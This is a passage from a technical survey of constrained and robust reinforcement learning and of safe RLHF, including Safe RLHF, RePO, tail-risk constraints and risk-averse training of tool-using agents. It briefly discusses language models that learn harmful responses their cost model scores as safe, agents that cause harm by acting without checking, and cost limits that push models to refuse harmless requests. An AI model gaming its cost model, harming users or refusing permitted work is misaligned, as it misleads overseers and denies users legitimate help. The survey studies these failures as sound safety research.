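Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. The theorem assumes that the search for worst-case dynamics makes an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the policy's value. $M$ measures how much the old policy's visits to any one state can differ between two environments in the set, and it is certain to be finite only if runs can start in every state. A similar bound limits the loss of worst-case reward. If the old policy is over the limit, both bounds loosen as the excess grows.

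The bound is too loose to provide any assurance. With two actions, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, it permits an excess of at least 2.4 million, even with $M=1$ and a perfect search. Yet the discounted total cannot exceed 200, because Sun and colleagues assume that each step contributes at most 1. Even at $\gamma=0.9$, the bound permits an excess of 300 when the total cannot exceed 10. With continuous actions, $|A|$ is infinite, so the theorem does not cover the simulated robot in their experiments.

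The experimental results are better than the bound suggests. Sun and colleagues tested their method on three small problems, with five runs on each. They compared it with PCPO, which ignores uncertainty, and with a robust method that ignores the cost limit.

- In the gambler problem, only the new method met the limit throughout training. Its reward came close to that of the robust method without a limit.
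- In N-chain, all three methods met the limit, but PCPO settled on a policy with less reward.
- In Frozen-Lake, only the new method met the limit, and it earned more reward than PCPO.

Another experiment trained neural networks on Point-Gather, with a cost limit of 0.1 and random noise perturbing the environment. The new method earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO, and its trained policy met the limit. These tests suggest that accounting for uncertainty helps, but they included no earlier robust method with a cost limit, so they do not show whether the new method improves on such methods.

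### Why strong duality can fail

Lagrangian methods have a further problem with uncertain dynamics. In an ordinary CMDP, the duality gap is zero because, for any two policies, a single policy can match the average share of time they spend in each state and action. Wang and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist when each policy faces its own worst-case dynamics, but they left open whether this produces a duality gap.

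*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* answers this with a two-state example, which can be pictured as a machine that is either running or paused. The machine starts out running, and each step of running earns 1 and costs 1. While it runs, the agent can leave it on or try to pause it for one step. An attempt succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. If the agent tries with probability $y$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the worst-case reward and cost are

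$$J_R=\frac{4}{2+0.75y},\qquad J_C=\frac{4}{2+0.25y}.$$

Reward and cost are equal in any one environment, but their worst cases occur in different environments, because reward is lowest where pausing usually works and cost is highest where pausing usually fails.

With a limit of 1.9, the agent must try to pause at least 42% of the time, which gives a worst-case reward of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, so the duality gap is 0.027. The paper reports a gap of 21/22, but its threshold corresponds to a cost limit of 1, which no policy can meet, since even an agent that always tries to pause has a worst-case cost of 1.78.

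The dual value of 1.755 is the average reward the agent would get by always leaving the machine on in 55% of runs and always trying to pause it in the other 45%. No single policy matches this mixture. Trying to pause 37% of the time gives the same reward, but the cost of 1.911 is over the limit. Trying 42% of the time gives the same cost as the mixture but less reward. According to the paper, Zhang and co-authors restored strong duality in 2024 by letting the agent draw a deterministic policy at the start of each run. But the limit then holds only on average over the draws, and here the machine would exceed it in the 55% of runs where it is always left on.

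Lagrangian methods can still work despite the gap, as the paper acknowledges. The gap in this example is less than 2% of the reward.

### Robust methods without a multiplier

The paper's own algorithm, rectified robust policy optimisation, avoids duality by improving one quantity at a time. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and cost, and then does one of three things:

1. If the cost is over the limit by more than a tolerance, it changes the policy to reduce cost.
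2. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is below the current target by more than the tolerance, it changes the policy to raise reward.
3. If both are acceptable, it makes the current reward the new target and keeps track of the best acceptable policy so far, which it returns at the end.

As printed, the third case leaves the policy unchanged, so later rounds would make no progress. An implementation needs to add a reward step there.

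The paper proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, down to an error term proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. The tolerance on the cost limit also includes this term. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the uncertainty is large, which is when robustness matters most. An earlier version left out the term, and the paper credits a public review discussion with finding the mistake.

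In a small grid world, the agent trained without slipping and then faced slippery ground. The robust method learned a longer, safer path, while a similar method without robustness took the shortest one. In a task where a car must climb a hill without speeding, gravity was made 20% stronger, and the robust method sped much less. On a simulated half-cheetah with an energy limit, it earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit.

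Other recent methods also avoid the multiplier. Kitamura and co-authors (2025) use a binary search, which *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) criticises because it needs many samples and can fail when the estimates are noisy. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, need no such search. They prove that their method finds a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the iterations. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) instead learns a model of the dynamics and trains the agent's policy alongside an adversary's. It uses the model's remaining uncertainty to compute optimistic and pessimistic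 estimates of both returns.

### Agents that keep learning

A robust policy is fixed in advance for every environment in the set, but an agent can instead adapt when its environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested adaptation on three simulated robots with five seeds each. A half-cheetah and an ant had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug, and then repeat the sequence.

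The table shows results for five methods. The first figure in each cell is reward, or success rate for the arm. The second is forgetting, which is the drop in performance when a task returns, relative to what the agent gained by learning it. The third is the average total cost per visit to a task.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079, 0.24, 7,368 | 3,282, 0.02, 9,181 | 89%, 0.44, 112,210 |
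| CPO | 1,536, 0.59, 496 | 2,709, 0.30, 886 | 85%, 0.56, 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554, 0.28, 831 | 2,676, 0.00, 1,010 | 12%, 0.03, 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488, 0.24, 577 | 2,689, 0.01, 801 | 1%, −0.62, 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631, 0.18, 393 | 2,690, 0.05, 312 | 14%, 0.07, 25,014 |

CPO forgot the most on every robot. Coursey and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it learned faster on the ant, so its performance could fall further when the task changed. CPO's cost also rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and it rose again when the button task returned. CPO's theory doesn't cover these task changes, because it predicts a new policy's cost in the environment that produced the data.

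Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC trains PPO on the reward minus five times the cost, and uses elastic weight consolidation to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. It had the lowest cost on the half-cheetah and the ant, but rarely completed the arm's tasks. Most of the safety probably comes from the cost penalty, since with consolidation alone the half-cheetah's cost was 6,423 and its forgetting was no lower than with PPO. They did not test the cost penalty alone, so it isn't clear how much the consolidation contributes.

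All of these agents learn about a change by acting in the changed environment, so they may exceed the limit before they adapt. A robust policy can avoid this, but only for changes that the designer included in the uncertainty set.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

Mankowitz and colleagues chose their three alterations by hand, which they describe as common practice because engineers often know which parts of a system vary. Russel and colleagues instead derive the set from data. For a state and action observed $n$ times, in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they allow the next-state probabilities to differ from the estimates by a total of

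$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that the true dynamics lie outside the set. In their experiments, they set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and call it a confidence parameter. If they meant 90% confidence, the value should have been 0.1, because 0.9 guarantees only 10%.

Suppose the robot slipped on 4% of 100 observed crossings, in a problem with two states and two actions. With $\alpha=0.05$, the set includes slip chances of up to 21%. With 10,000 crossings, the upper end falls to 5.7%. The formula is very conservative in larger problems. With 100 states and 100 crossings, the upper end is 66%. The table shows how the upper end of the set affects the policy under the limit of 5.

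| Highest slip chance in the set | Largest share of runs on the shortcut | Cost if the true chance is 4% | Cost if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 4 | 10 |
| 5.7% | 88% | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 8% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 21% | 24% | 0.95 | 2.4 |

A wider set protects against more errors but gives up more reward when the simulator is accurate. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a policy chosen for its worst-case performance can earn far less than the best possible reward under some of the models. If the set is too wide, there may be no policy that meets the limit in every environment.

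When real costs are at most double the simulated ones, the designer can get the same protection from ordinary CPO by halving the limit. In the ice example, a limit of 2.5 with a 4% chance of slipping also allows the shortcut in 62.5% of runs. Halving the limit is much simpler than searching for worst-case dynamics, but it also restricts behaviour whose cost the simulator predicts correctly.

The limit is not guaranteed outside the set. In the ice example, the cost rises only gradually as the true slip chance passes the upper end, but a set can omit some dangers entirely. Sun and colleagues' reweighting formula multiplies the simulator's probabilities, so if the simulated robot never slips, the probability of a slip stays at zero after reweighting. Sets that limit the total difference in probabilities, such as Russel and colleagues', can include slips that the simulator leaves out, as long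 as the designer has included "slipped" among the possible states.

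## Is the same formulation used to train language models?

Yes, since 2023 researchers have trained language models to be as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harm of their responses under a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences between responses, and Safe RLHF adds a learned cost that measures harm. It solves the same constrained problem as CPO, but with a Lagrangian method instead of CPO's update.

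A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which fits the CMDP as follows.

| In a CMDP | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt, $x$ |
| Action | The next token |
| Later state | The prompt and the response so far |
| Run | The whole response, $y$ |
| Reward | A helpfulness score from a reward model, given at the last token |
| Cost | A harm score from a cost model, given at the last token |

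The problem is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$, where both averages are over prompts $x$ and the model's responses $y$. The dynamics are known, since the next state is the old text plus the new token. However, the scores are uncertain, because a program can't count harmful statements as reliably as a simulator counts collisions.

### Learning the cost from human judgements

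For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately by helpfulness and harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness but a refusal does for harmlessness.

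The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. It gives each response a score such that the probability of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of 2 points means a preference of 88%. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but also uses the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, its loss is

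$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1C(x,y_1)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_2C(x,y_2)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

Crowdworkers were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preference also improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgements. This is some evidence for Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" makes learning easier.

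### What does a limit of −3 mean?

Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. For a single response, a cost of −3 means that the cost model gives it a 4.7% chance of being harmful, since $\sigma(-3)=0.047$. But the limit applies to the average cost, and an average of −3 does not imply an average chance of harm of 4.7%. A model meets the limit if 80% of its responses cost −5 and 20% cost +5, or if half cost −20 and half cost +14.

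A robot's cost is normally zero or more, so a limit on the average cost also limits how often large costs can occur. In language model training, costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average, and the limit does not restrict the share of responses that are harmful.

Without the safety labels, even the cost model's zero point is arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains its cost model on rankings alone. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to a prompt doesn't change the training loss, but it can change whether a policy meets the limit. People would find it easier to choose a limit such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", an example from *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). Assigning a cost of 1 to each harmful response and 0 to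 each safe one would express this limit, although a model would still have to judge which responses are harmful.

### A multiplier instead of a trust-region step

Safe RLHF trains the language model with PPO. For each token, PPO compares the new policy's probability with the old policy's. Once the ratio of new to old falls below 0.9 or rises above 1.1 in the direction that improves the objective, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. A separate penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model discourages the policy from drifting far from that model over the course of training.

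The multiplier $\lambda$ combines the two advantages into one:

$$\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. The 2023 paper's printed loss instead clips the reward and cost terms separately, using the same formula for both. For the cost term, this has the opposite of the intended effect, because it lets the ratio keep moving in the direction that lowers cost and blocks the correction of changes that have raised it. Combining the advantages before clipping avoids this.

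After each update, the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k\,(J_C-d),$$

with a moving average of recent costs as the estimate of $J_C$. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha=0.04$, the value in the last two rounds, and an average cost 5 above the limit, a multiplier of 0.01 needs about 500 updates to return to 1.

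CPO has no such delay, but its step takes a lot of computation and memory for a model with 7 billion weights. The matrix $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Even with conjugate gradients, an update needs about 20 products with the matrix and storage for about four vectors as long as the list of weights, or 112 gigabytes at standard precision. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that TRPO's similar step becomes more demanding as the policy grows. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls TRPO's second-order methods "computationally prohibitive at scale" and presents PPO's clipping as the simple alternative.

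### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts. In each round they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round they also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

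After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's rating in human comparisons rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means people would prefer its responses to Alpaca's about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. Part of the test set came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The method covered single exchanges but not longer conversations.

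Fixed penalty weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the learned multiplier. These were the only moderate weights tested, so another fixed weight might have matched the multiplier.

Researchers still use this set-up. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's objective and released models as a test problem, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. These research experiments are not evidence of how companies train their own products.

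### Stopping safe responses from offsetting harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting harmful ones. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $C(x,y)$ with $\max(0,\,C(x,y))$, so a very safe response counts the same as a barely safe one. The average of this quantity is zero only if no response is harmful, which is the requirement Dai and colleagues started from and relaxed because it was hard to enforce.

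In each batch, RePO trains on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus a weighted cost for harmful ones. The weight grows with the average rectified cost and never falls, so the method needs to cap it. Any Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero has the same problem.

The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO learns directly from preference data, first for one goal and then for the other. The evaluations with the cost model and with GPT-4 used largely different sets of prompts.

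| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| | SACPO | −8.3 | 81% | 60% |
| | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

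Safe RLHF's result on Llama clearly shows the compensation, because the average cost is far below zero even though the same cost model rates 23% of the responses as harmful. RePO was the safest method on both models and slightly improved the reward, but GPT-4 still often rated its responses unsafe.

### Limits on the tail

Other methods keep the original costs but require more than a low average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard error must be within the limit. The algorithm then tests the trained model on held-out prompts and returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot confirm that the average cost is within the limit. With 1,000 test responses and a standard deviation of 5, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.26. The margin shrinks as the number of responses grows, so the method protects against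 an unlucky sample but not against rare severe harm. The printed algorithm does not subtract the limit before the test, so it is correct only for a limit of zero.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed. The new model has to improve on a reference model by at least $\kappa$:

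$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts. Equal weights count all responses alike, and putting all the weight on the highest-cost responses corresponds to CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of responses.

The constraint adds up improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 0, and the new model's responses cost −12 in 90% of cases and +100 in the other 10%. With equal weights, the improvement is 10.8, which satisfies the $\kappa=10$ used in the experiments, even though a tenth of the responses have become much worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such deterioration vanishes, which they expect to happen by the end of training.

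They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of weights, using three seeds for each. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with the CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 88% with a version based on VaR. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. Weights that rose smoothly towards the tail did better, with 30.4% of comparisons judged less harmful and 20.7% more harmful. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

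CVaR can also go into the objective instead of a constraint. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the reward over the worst responses to each prompt, then maximises the average of these values across prompts. This guards against an occasional bad response to an ordinary prompt, but a few prompts with consistently harmful responses can still have little effect on the overall average.

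### CPO's multiplier without the matrix

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, recompute the multiplier at every update, as CPO does, but without second derivatives. Their method is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Such training can undo earlier safety training. In CPO's notation, with $g$ now the direction that most improves the task and $b$ and $c$ the gradient and current excess of the safety constraint, the update moves along

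$$g-\nu b,\qquad \nu=\max\left(0,\;\frac{g^Tb+\kappa c}{b^Tb}\right).$$

This is CPO's formula for $\nu$ with the identity matrix in place of $H$ and a constant $\kappa$ in place of the trust region's multiplier. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate, which makes the predicted excess after the step zero whenever the correction is active. The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

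The constraint allows at most 5% of safe example responses to become noticeably less likely, meaning that their loss rises by more than 0.1. A count has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smoother, stricter condition. With the settings in the experiments, the average of $\max(0,\text{rise in loss})$ must be at most 0.005. This guarantees the 5% limit because the average would exceed 0.005 if more than 5% of the responses had rises above 0.1. RePO uses the same rectification.

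In the hardest test, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and half taught school mathematics. Plain fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful responses from 35% to 64% and its accuracy in mathematics from 17% to 63%. With the constraint, the harmful share was 36%, but accuracy reached only 27%. The constraint also keeps a model near its starting rate of harmful responses, even if that rate is high. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 55% of the test prompts before its safety training and 79% after it, and the constrained model stayed at 79%.

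### Agents that use tools

Rare disasters matter more when a language model can delete files or change accounts. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such models on harmless requests with an occasional hidden hazard. Acting immediately usually works, whereas checking first slightly lowers the reward every time but prevents almost all of the harm.

TAP changes the objective instead of adding a constraint. It maximises the entropic risk, $\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$ with $\beta=-2$, which gives low rewards exponentially more weight. If acting at once earns 1 in 90% of cases and −5 in the rest, while checking always earns 0.3, then acting at once has the higher average reward (0.4 against 0.3), but checking has the higher entropic risk (0.3 against −3.8). TAP first rescales the rewards within each group of attempts at the same task, so that its risk aversion does not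 weaken as the attempts become more alike.

The baselines were GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, and GRPO with a learned multiplier on the rate of harm. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks. Harm is the share of hazardous cases in which the agent caused harm, and completion is the share of hazard-free cases in which it finished the task.

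| Method | SafeTask: harm, completion | CAPE-Bench: harm, completion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6%, 96.7% | 31.2%, 64.8% |
| GRPO | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.3%, 85.9% |
| GRPO with a multiplier | 99.1%, 99.4% | 91.4%, 95.3% |
| TAP | 66.5%, 99.0% | 0.0%, 94.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the multiplier changes little. That holds for all three models on SafeTask, but on CAPE-Bench the multiplier reduced Gemma-3-4B's harm from 98.6% to 67.6%. Limiting the rate of harm may still be the right requirement despite the failures. Hazards occur in about 12% of SafeTask cases, so an agent that never checks causes harm in about 12% of all cases and would violate a 1% limit. Either the limit used was too loose or training did not enforce it. GRPO's rescaling may be part of the cause, because it largely cancels the effect of a larger penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 8 still left harm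 above 94% on SafeTask for every model.

### When the cost model is wrong

All methods that limit a learned cost depend on the cost model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues' first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful, but the next two were only 84.5% and 85.9% accurate. Training makes such errors more harmful than they would be in a random sample, because it favours responses whose cost the cost model underestimates, including harmful ones it classifies as safe.

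Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and evaluation. On Alpaca-7B, it rated Safe RLHF's responses safer than SACPO's, while GPT-4 rated SACPO's safer. The disagreement could be due to exploitation of the cost model during training or to the difference in prompts between the two evaluations.

A stricter constraint does not help with errors in the cost model. If the cost model gives a certain type of harmful response a cost of −5, RePO treats it as safe, and a larger held-out test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Collecting new human judgements of the latest model's responses, as Dai and colleagues did in each round, gives people a chance to catch harmful responses that the model has learned to produce because the cost model scores them as safe.

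A cost limit also doesn't stop a model from refusing harmless requests, since a refusal has a low cost. The reward is meant to discourage these refusals, but it may be too weak when the limit is strict. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) therefore adds a second constraint on refusing safe prompts.
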